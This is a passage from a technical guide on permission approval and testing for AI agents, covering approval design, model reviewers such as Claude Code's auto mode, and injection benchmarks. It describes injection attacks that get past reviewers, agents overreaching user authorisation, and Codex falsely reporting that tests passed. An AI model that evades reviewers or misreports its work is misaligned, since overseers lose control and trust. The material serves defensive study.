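Endorsing a whole email has a similar weakness, because one decision covers every instruction in it, including any the user overlooked or the mail program did not display. A harness could reduce this risk by having the quarantined model copy the ten jobs into a short plain-text list and asking the user to endorse only the list. An attacker might still get a false job onto the list, but the user would see exactly the text that the planner would read.

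## Approving extra permissions during a task

Even when a designer sets permissions carefully in advance, some legitimate step will need one the agent lacks. For example, a shopping agent may discover that it needs to log in before it can pay. When the harness refuses such a call, the agent can look for another way to finish within its permissions or ask for more. Asking is safe because a request changes nothing by itself. Someone outside the agent's context who holds the permission must grant it, and ordinary code then records the grant. The record must be stored where no tool call can write to it, because an agent that can edit its own settings may be able to turn off confirmations, as Copilot once could.

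The answer must also arrive through a channel that neither the agent nor anyone writing to it can use. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a red-team exercise in which an agent twice asked for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who was not the agent's owner but was talking to it in the same conversation.

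### What makes an approval valid

European payment rules offer a precedent. They tie the code that a payer enters to the amount and the payee, require the payer to see both, and cancel the code if either changes. Kodathala and colleagues apply the same reasoning to agents. Extended to cover tools and files, it gives these conditions:

- The agent can neither produce the approval nor alter it.
- The prompt shows the operation and arguments that the harness will run. If it includes the agent's explanation, it labels that text as unverified.
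- The approval covers that operation only, and works once.
- It expires if the harness does not use it soon.
- A later change to the tool, or to a file the operation uses, voids it.

A hash can tie an approval to one exact tool call. In Kodathala and colleagues' design, a gateway on a separate machine converts each tool call to a standard form, Δ, which includes every argument. It computes the hash *h* = H(Δ), builds the approval prompt from Δ, and sends the prompt to the user's phone, which signs an approval for *h*. The gateway then runs the call it stored. If the agent substitutes a different call, Δ′, the approval does not apply, because H(Δ′) ≠ *h*.

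A hash can detect changes only in the data it was computed from. A command that runs a script usually identifies the script by its path, so the command's hash stays the same if someone rewrites the script after the user approves. To meet the last condition, a designer should also hash the script's contents and the tool's description and version, and check these hashes again just before the call runs.

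When an operation recurs so often that approving each instance would be tiresome, the user can approve a bounded grant, such as five payments to one supplier, each under £50, before midnight. The grant should also limit the total amount. In scripted tests by Kodathala and colleagues, an agent that split a large payment into small ones always got past a limit on single payments but never past a limit on the total.

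Many agents don't meet these conditions. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent harnesses, though not those of the proprietary coding agents. In four of the eight they could test for this, the call that ran could differ from the one the user had approved. They could check seven for a limit on how many approval requests an agent could send during one run, and none had one.

### One request, handled well and badly

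Suppose a mail assistant is allowed to send messages only within the company. Its user, Nadia, asks it to email a quarterly report to her accountant, who works outside the company. The assistant has also read an email containing an injection, so the message it proposes also blind-copies the attacker. Kodathala and colleagues tested an attack of this kind.

| | Handled badly | Handled well |
|---|---|---|
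| Where the prompt appears | In the chat, where the agent writes | In a window that only the harness controls |
| What it shows | The agent's description: "Send the report to your accountant" | Both recipients, the full message and the attached file |
| What Nadia does | Approves, because the description matches her request | Refuses, then approves a new request without the blind copy |
| What the approval covers | All outside mail for the rest of the session | That message, once, within five minutes |
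| If the report changes before it is sent | The new version goes out | The approval lapses and Nadia gets a new prompt |
| What the agent can do next | Send anything to anyone | Send mail within the company |

Kodathala and colleagues showed both kinds of prompt to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved the message when the prompt came from the agent's description and refused it when the prompt came from the actual call. Across all the attacks, the models caught 30% from descriptions and 98% from calls. They also refused 16% of harmless requests when shown the calls, mostly because of placeholder text in the test material. No people took part, so the study did not measure how often someone like Nadia would notice the extra address.

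An approver who sees only the exact command cannot always tell what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine command that clears out old build files. The command reads a separate file that specifies what to delete, so in one project it removes only old build files, while in another it deletes the source code and its history.

The Caper system runs a command in a sandbox without network access, records what changed, and gives that record to a model that approves or refuses. If the model refuses, Caper discards the changes. The researchers tested it on pairs of tasks with identical requests and commands, where the command ran a harmful program in one task and a harmless program in the other. An approver that read only the conversation blocked 61.8% of the harmless commands. With the record of effects, it blocked 1.0%, and the share of dangerous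 tasks that ended in harm fell from 17.6% to 7.8%. A program that detects the sandbox could still run harmlessly there and do damage later, which the researchers did not test.

### How people answer approval prompts

People who see many prompts in a row tend to stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most of the requests are probably harmless and a careful reviewer would accept those too. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, which is more telling because plans are rarer and easier to understand than shell commands.

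Anthropic also ran a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The classifier that Claude Code uses in auto mode, a separate model from the agent, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains only part of the failure, because most testers approved the command even when they had seen few prompts.

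The classifier also blocked nearly every command that the testers blocked, plus 800 that they approved. The testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, barely more than the classifier alone, so a person who clicks through prompts adds little as a backup.

The study has several limits. Testers worked in an artificial environment on code that was not theirs, so a bad approval had no consequences for them, but knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. The dangerous command replaced an ordinary one, so it may have had little to do with the task and been easier for a classifier to catch than an action that goes slightly too far. Anthropic also sells the product, and its account of the study does not include the number of harmless commands the classifier blocked in the same sessions.

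People did better in Yan's experiment, where participants who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the overreach. They saw only 18 prompts, each describing in plain language the data, recipient or amount involved. They were selective, approving 88% of unrequested calls to an airport but only 21% of public posts about the user's travels. A second group saw only the actions that a model had flagged as doubtful. The model flagged all seven overreaching actions, but people approved 46% of them. The two studies differ in too many ways to show why Yan's participants did better, but the short, readable prompts are a plausible reason.

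Many users turn permission prompts off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses permissions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had shown a command but not what it would do to the files.

Repeated approval is also weak evidence of what a user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that people may keep approving requests because they are tired or facing a deadline. A harness should therefore ask the user before turning repeated approvals into a standing rule.

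A designer can try to have the agent ask for approval less often, but must choose carefully which actions still need it. Kodathala and colleagues simulated a reviewer who grows less careful with every approval prompt. Attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions when the agent never asked and in 35% when it asked about everything. Asking only about amounts and new payees lowered the rate to 31%, but most of the attacks that still succeeded were ones that no longer triggered a prompt. Kodathala and colleagues guessed how quickly the reviewer would tire, and other guesses changed which policy did best.

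### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's alternative to these prompts is auto mode, which became the default on several plans in August 2026. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, while non-interactive sessions started in Manual mode, which uses ordinary permission prompts.

The classifier reviews only some actions. Anthropic says that rules denying an action or requiring a prompt for it apply first. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the harness then lets the agent read files, search, and edit files inside the project without review. It also follows the user's allow rules, except very broad ones, such as one permitting any Python command. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and the creation of sub-agents.

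The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes everything the agent writes about its actions, so that this text cannot lead the classifier to approve something. It also removes tool outputs, because an attacker's text usually enters through them. A separate scanner checks those outputs and adds a warning to the agent's context if they look like an injection.

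This makes the classifier harder to manipulate but leaves it with less information. If the agent proposes to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

A review has up to two stages. In the first, the classifier gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks the action, it reviews the same material again and reasons before deciding. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, compared with 0.4% for the two stages together, but adding the second stage also lets through more of the dangerous actions.

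When the classifier refuses an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and hands control to a person. In Anthropic's original design, the run ends at that point if no person is available.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what a user authorised. It missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. For example, if a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the classifier could accept this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history, which the request does not mention.

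Anthropic has changed auto mode since that test. The classifier should now never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, even if the user asks for them. It also checks whether code is going to a public or a private destination. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic cases. Anthropic then strengthened it, and the miss rate on those cases fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic has not published a new figure for the 52 real actions.

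Consent remains a weak point because the classifier treats the user's messages as a record of what the user has approved. *Ajar* (2026), a study of agent defences, reports that auto mode allowed every tested call when the user's own message contained the instruction to make it. If a user pastes in text from a stranger's email, the classifier could therefore treat instructions in that text as the user's consent.

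### Approval in other coding agents

By late 2026, OpenAI's Codex also has a model that can approve actions, but it reviews only requests to leave a sandbox, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The model approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

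*When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that the reviewer in OpenAI's Codex receives the agent's own messages and can open relevant files. It can therefore inspect a script before approving the command that runs it, which Claude Code's classifier cannot do. But seeing the agent's messages also gives the agent a chance to influence its reviewer. Claude Code's classifier doesn't receive those messages. When Anthropic tried adding them, along with tool outputs, the classifier did worse on overreaching actions.

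Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of overreaching actions in their tests. Anthropic's figure is 83%, but OpenAI used synthetic cases and Anthropic used real ones, so the higher figure does not mean that OpenAI's reviewer is more reliable.

Qwen Code has an auto mode similar to Claude Code's. Copilot's command-line agent and Codex let users approve one action or grant wider permission for a session or longer. Devin, another coding agent, asks users to approve a plan instead of each step, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). The same survey found that most approval prompts in commercial agents show a raw command on a single line. By default, the general-purpose agent Manus gives no context when it asks whether to allow an action.

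*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compares such products with the research literature and concludes that users can often choose only between constant prompts and a model reviewer they have little control over.

### Whether a model may grant permission

The best argument for letting a model grant permissions is that few users provide the careful review it would replace. The classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than the testers did, and its block rate did not fall as sessions got longer. Anthropic's data from real use also support this argument. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. However, a model graded the harm, and users had chosen their own modes, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work they were doing.

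Trębacz and colleagues add that separating the main agent from the reviewer helps even if both are models. Developers train the main agent to finish tasks, so it may treat the need for approval as an obstacle, whereas the reviewer only decides whether an action should run. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that this is better than constantly asking people to click to approve actions, but he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study still got through.

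The main objection is that a second model cannot guarantee anything either. Hiding tool outputs from it removes the easiest way to manipulate it, but the main agent still reads those outputs and chooses which actions to propose, so an attacker can try to steer the agent through steps that each look ordinary. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that Rehberger got past auto mode in up to 80% of his attempts, and that Anthropic told him it was working as designed. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic's position is that auto mode is a convenience and the real boundary is operating-system isolation combined with control of network traffic. The commissioned tests in which no attack on auto mode succeeded used a fixed set of injections.

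Wu and colleagues found another weakness in approvers that judge only text. With auto mode on, 14.8% of tasks in one benchmark ended in harm, compared with 19.7% without any approval. In another benchmark, where the harm was hidden inside a program, the figures were 62.7% and 71.6%. The researchers used other companies' models for both the agent and the classifier, so these are not error rates for Anthropic's released product. The results still suggest that a reviewer gains little from reading a command whose effects depend on a file it has not seen.

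The two companies that built these reviewers make limited claims for them. Anthropic says auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes systems, and still advises people to check major production changes themselves. Trębacz and colleagues do not expect such reviewers to provide deterministic guarantees. Microsoft's published design for agent approvals, which Kodathala and colleagues tested, does not accept a model's output in place of a required human decision.

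The harm a reviewer's mistake can do depends on what its approval allows. A classifier that can only refuse permitted actions adds no authority when it errs, but a reviewer that lets a command run outside the sandbox gives the agent authority it did not have. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". This is true of the settings, because turning the feature on does not widen the sandbox. But each approval has the same effect as a person's, so an attacker who misleads the reviewer into approving a command gets it run outside the sandbox.

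A model may therefore approve actions that someone can undo, within limits it cannot change. For instance, it can approve a download from a known package registry while fixed rules block any connection to an unknown server. OpenAI's network policy for its own use of Codex similarly blocks some destinations outright. A person should still have to approve publishing a release, paying a new supplier or changing the permission store, and will read such requests more carefully if they are rare.

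## Testing whether the permission boundary holds

An agent may pass an injection test because its model ignored the injection, because the permission check refused the resulting tool call, or because the test gave it no chance to do anything harmful. A single attack success rate does not show which of these happened. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt therefore separate three questions and use a different kind of test for each. The table uses their division and adds a test in which a hostile script replaces the model.

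| Question | What answers it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model resist injection? | A benchmark of attacks, such as AgentDojo | What an attacker can do when an injection works |
| Does the permission design block forbidden actions whatever the model does? | A hostile script in place of the model, and an exhaustive search of a finite model of the design | Whether the permissions are the right ones |
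| Do the permissions say what the organisation meant? | An audit of the policy | Whether the software enforces them |

### Recording effects instead of the agent's account

All these tests need a more reliable record of what happened than the agent's own summary. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents small programming tasks and checked their code with hidden tests. Codex carried out 36 steps under a one-page rules file. In 11 of them, it announced that the work was finished and every test had passed, although the code failed more than half of the hidden tests. Codex had followed a rule in the file that conflicted with the task. The tests it had written itself did pass, so it may have been reporting those results accurately. Anyone relying on its messages would still have scored all 11 steps as successes.

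Dhuri based every verdict on records outside the agents' control: the hidden tests, the changes to the code, and the request logs of a mock service and of the gate in front of it. For a mail assistant, the equivalent is a test mail server that records each message and its recipients. The tester can use decoy accounts and compare the files and the permission store before and after each run. A new entry in the permission store is a failure even if the agent has not used it.

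Testers need a separate inventory of what agents can access in the test environment. Dhuri's harness accidentally left four companies' access keys where every agent could read them, and one run printed all four. No agent used another company's key, but the study was not designed to test whether they would.

### What AgentDojo measures

AgentDojo gives an agent simulated applications for banking, travel, Slack and office work. It combines 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases. In each case, the benchmark places an injection in data the agent will read and lets the agent run its ordinary loop. *AutoDojo* explains that the agent's tool calls change the state of a sandbox, and that the benchmark uses this state for scoring. An attempted theft therefore counts as a success only if the money moves in the simulated bank.

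The benchmark also scores whether the agent completed the user's task. Testers should report both results, because an agent that does nothing will never carry out an attack. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt point out that a run can show no violation only because the agent never attempted an action with any effect.

Narisetty and colleagues found a milder form of this problem when they ran AgentDojo's office tasks and no attack succeeded, even without a defence. In the one case they examined, the injection reached the model, but the model did not follow it and instead answered the user's question about a calendar. The agent could achieve half of the six attack goals when the researchers asked for them directly, so the test could have registered a successful attack. But with no successful attacks to prevent, these tasks could not show whether a defence helped.

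Logging the model's proposed tool calls separately from their effects is useful. In the CapScope experiment, the harness stopped the injected action in most of the runs where the model proposed it, so a low effect rate alone would not have shown how often the model was misled.

### Giving the attacker control of the planner

Testers should be able to check the permission boundary without a successful injection. They can disconnect the model and have a script send the harness whatever tool calls an attacker might want. The test assumes that the attacker fully controls the agent. The script needs no injection text, takes few resources to run, and can repeat the same calls after every software update.

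The test passes if no forbidden effect occurs and the permission store stays the same. If the check is deterministic, a single forbidden effect reveals a fault, so there is no need to estimate a success rate. The script should cover every operation and every protected file in the audit of write access. If the agent has a shell, the script should also run shell commands, since a test that only calls named tools would miss what those commands can do.

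Calls that differ slightly from an authorised one are especially informative tests. If Nadia's assistant is allowed to send one report to her accountant, the script should try to send the same message with an extra recipient, a different attachment, or an expired approval. It should also send the authorised message, because a check that refuses everything would pass all the other tests.

*The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) includes tests of both kinds. It studies browser agents that, after reading injected text, authorise access the user's task never mentioned. A gate outside the agent allowed all 73 authorised runs and refused all five in which the agent submitted an approval for the wrong account. The researchers operated the service themselves, so they could see every request. They also gave the gate the correct permissions, so the results measure only enforcement. Five runs would be few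 for a model whose behaviour varies, but a deterministic gate is better tested with many different near misses than with many repetitions of one.

The tester should then switch the check off in a disposable copy of the system and confirm that the forbidden calls succeed. Otherwise, calls that fail because of an expired password or a misspelled address could make the boundary look effective. Dhuri lost this comparison because a script error left the gate on in most of the runs meant to go without it. Those runs also show why ordinary tasks are a poor test of a gate. In 90 steps with the gate on, agents tried to cross a boundary only five times. The gate blocked all of the resulting requests, but there were only 11.

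A check that worked in another system still needs testing in the one a designer will deploy. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and the main principle of CaMeL to agents that use a shell. On matched sets of 200 cases, it could not distinguish the attack success rate under either defence from that of the undefended agent. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptations, which left out much of CaMeL. Still, rules written for named tools may offer little protection once an agent can reach the same objects through shell commands.

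### Searching every behaviour of a finite model

A scripted test tries only the calls its author thought of. An exhaustive search can do better if the designer first reduces the system to a finite model, a description with a limited number of states and moves between them. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt built an evaluator called SLED to run this kind of search. The tester specifies the principals, permissions, data and tools, the rules for moving between states, and a property that must always hold. Wherever the language model would act, SLED tries every proposal the interface allows, including those a real language model would be unlikely to make.

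The mail assistant whose harness checks recipients against an approved list is a small example. Suppose the state records whether an outsider's address is on the list and whether the assistant has sent mail to it. Both are false at the start. The assistant may edit the list and send mail to any address on it. The property to check is that the outsider never receives mail from the assistant.

| State | Proposal | Result |
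|---|---|---|
| Not on the list, no mail sent | Send to the outsider | Refused, so the state stays the same |
| Not on the list, no mail sent | Add the outsider to the list | Allowed, so the outsider is now on the list |
| On the list, no mail sent | Send to the outsider | Allowed, which violates the property |

The search returns the two steps that cause the violation, which are editing the list and then sending the mail. If the designer removes permission to edit the list, the harness refuses both proposals at the start and the system never leaves its first state. The search is then complete, so its result holds for any number of proposals.

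However, it holds only for the system in the model. If the real assistant also has a shell that can edit the list, but the designer left it out of the model, the search will miss the violation. The script in the previous test might find the violation, since it runs against the real software.

Tests of the real software cannot show that it will never fail. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that no finite number of observed interactions is enough, because two systems could behave identically throughout the test and differ afterwards. A finite model avoids this problem by fixing in advance how the system will behave.

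The model also has to include any further agent runs that a task might start. In a constructed set of 20 tasks, 12 depended on such runs, and SLED could not clear any of them when the model left the runs out. When the model included the runs, SLED cleared seven of the 12 tasks and found violations in the other five, which the researchers had caused with a deliberately faulty defence.

Even small systems can be too large to search completely. SLED finished searching five configurations, each with 30 or 58 states. Of 12 larger environments, it finished only three at a search depth of three. One of the others had three principals, nine data items and three actions, but SLED had found about 240 million sequences when it reached the one-hour limit. A designer will probably have to model one part of an agent at a time, such as the route from a request for permission to a stored grant.

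A search that finds no violation may also be uninformative because of the way the model is written. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's other evaluator, SLED-V, weakens one rule at a time and repeats the check. If no weakened rule leads to a violation, the original result is not evidence that the defence enforces the property. In the mail example, restoring the editing permission should bring the violation back.

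### Auditing what the permissions say

Testing whether a system enforces its permission rules doesn't show whether those rules allow too much. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. It counts 5% whose rules allowed any command and another 43% whose rules allowed a general-purpose program such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who had written a rule, but even in the second case they add up to almost a quarter of all active users. Someone who allowed Python commands may only have wanted the agent to run tests, but if the agent used Python for something else, an enforcement test would find nothing wrong, because the rule allows that too.

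An audit compares the rules with the judgement of the people responsible for the data. The tester describes concrete actions to them and asks whether the agent should be able to take each one. The tester looks up what the policy allows only after they answer, because people may defend a rule they have just read. Every disagreement between their answers and the policy is either an error in the policy or a sign that the organisation has not decided what the agent should be allowed to do.

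The cases should include identical operations with different authorisation, such as a change to the mailing list requested by the finance director and the same change requested by a contractor. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested guardrails on 40 scenarios, each with four authorisation contexts. This produced 160 test inputs, which the paper does not count as independent scenarios. The method would also suit a policy audit, since a rule that ignores who authorised an action will give the same answer in all four contexts.

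### Why a fixed set of attacks misleads

A fixed benchmark is useful for comparing one version of an agent with the next, but it measures resistance to attacks written before the defence existed. Most of the twelve model-level defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked had looked strong on such benchmarks.

*AutoDojo* makes adaptive testing practical to run routinely. A language model rewrites injections using only the results of earlier ones, without information about which defence is in use. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, the classifier PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let 28.0% of the adapted attacks succeed. Five defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero on that agent, but only Progent did so against the adapted attacks.

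The placement of injections can distort a test score as much as their wording. Given the difference that Fu and colleagues found between static files and error messages, a tester who puts injections only in files could badly underestimate the risk. The test set should cover every source in the agent's inventory.

An attacker can reword an injection to evade a classifier, but rewording will not change how a deterministic rule treats a given tool call. The attacker can instead look for a harmful action that the rules already allow, influence a model that writes the rules, exploit a wrong label, or mislead the person who approves exceptions. Narisetty and colleagues set out a protocol for testing a permission system against an adaptive attacker who knows the policy. The tester records how often attacks succeed, how many tasks the agent completes, how often it asks for endorsement, and how much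 work the check adds.

### An adaptive test of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues ran part of this protocol on Progent. They used the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo applications, with every attack goal for that application. A small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, acted as the agent and also wrote Progent's policies. The adaptive attack described the harmful action as harmless and already authorised, to get the model to permit it. The table gives averages over three runs.

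| | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success in banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success in Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success in office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Mean tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The office tasks lower every mean but don't help compare the conditions. Without them, the means are about 39%, 6% and 4%, so Progent's reduction is still roughly sixfold.

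The researchers think the milder wording aimed at the policy-writing model also made the agent less likely to act on the injection. If so, the fall from 4.2% to 2.6% may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence, so it is not good evidence that Progent resists adaptive attacks better than ordinary ones. Logging every policy change would let testers count how often the attack obtained the permission it needed, whether or not the agent then used it.

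The three runs gave similar results, which shows that the measurement is repeatable. But they repeated the same few tasks, so they are weak evidence about other tasks. The team tried only one attack template. It did not optimise an attack using access to the model's internals, or test one limited to tools that Progent already allowed. LaunchSafe, the company behind the study, also builds security tools on the same principle as Progent. However, the results are close to the 0.5% to 4.2% that Progent's designers reported for their adaptive attacks on GPT-4o, and *AutoDojo* reports findings consistent with the study's.

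In this test, Progent reduced the number of completed tasks by about two-fifths, and the defended agent made about 15 times as many model calls per task.

### How much zero successes can show

In the commissioned test of Claude Code's auto mode, Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against any of the three Claude models. The true success rate could still be above zero, and standard statistics give an upper limit for it.

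If each of *n* independent attempts has probability *p* of succeeding, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The answer depends on what counts as an independent attempt.

| Assumption | *n* | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| All 720 runs are independent | 720 | 0.42%, or about 1 in 240 |
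| Only the 72 scenarios are independent | 72 | 4.1%, or about 1 in 25 |

The larger figure is safer for planning. Ten runs of one scenario share the same task and the same injection, so a model that resists the injection in the first run will probably resist it in the rest. If all ten runs always had the same result, the last nine would add no information.

The truth probably lies between these extremes. A common approximation divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between those runs. With *m* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.5, the 720 runs are equivalent to about 131 independent runs, and the upper bound is 2.3%. These results cannot be used to estimate *ρ*, because every run had the same outcome.

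In the same test, attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode in 42 of 720 runs (5.83%). Those successes could have come from as few as five scenarios or as many as 42. Anthropic's account does not give the breakdown by scenario, which would show how consistent the results were across repeated runs of the same scenario, at least for that model.

The test is also much better evidence about the Claude models than about auto mode, because attacks on those models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without auto mode. If each of the three models faced 720 attempts, about two of the 2,160 attacks succeeded, so auto mode could have prevented only about two. The comparison is more informative for GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's reviewer.

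Neither upper bound applies to attacks unlike those in the sample. Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, not against any of the three models tested. According to The Next Web's *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (2026), a researcher later reported a working attack outside the sample, after running three variants five times each.

Testing more scenarios lowers the upper bound. With no successes, a tester needs 59 independent scenarios to claim a rate below 5%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. But even a very large sample does not measure the rate for inputs it does not represent. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) reports no false alarms in 10,000 samples generated from templates, which gives an upper bound of 3.84 in 10,000 by a slightly different formula. The samples resembled the inputs that the check had been designed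 for, so the researchers ran a separate test with text from ten language models.

### What to repair after a failed test

| Failed test | What it indicates | What to repair |
|---|---|---|
| The forbidden calls fail even with the check switched off | The test cannot detect a broken boundary | The test environment, before relying on any result |
| The model proposes injected actions, but the check refuses them | The model is easy to steer, though the boundary held | The model or its filters, and any tools the task does not need |
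| The hostile script causes a forbidden effect | A call avoids the check, or the check misreads its arguments | The uncovered route, the comparison of names, or an overly broad credential |
| The hostile script changes the permission store | An agent can rewrite the rules that limit it | Write access to the store, for every agent on the machine |
| The system runs a different call from the one someone approved | The approval is not tied to the exact operation | The link between the approval and the call |
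| The search of the finite model finds a violation | The rules permit harm in combination | The rules used in the sequence that the search returns |
| The search finds nothing, but the hostile script succeeds | The finite model omits a route, or the software does not follow its design | The faulty software and the incomplete model |
| The audit finds an allowed action that the data's owner would refuse | The policy is too broad | The rule, and the process that produced it |
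| The check refuses authorised actions | The policy is too narrow, or its records are incomplete | The missing permission or author record, or the way to request an exception |
| An adaptive attack does harm using only permitted calls | Untrusted text has too much influence over choices within the limits | The plan, the limits on arguments, or the permissions left after reading |
| Attacks succeed only through one source | The inventory omits that source, or the harness trusts it too much | The inventory and the source's label |
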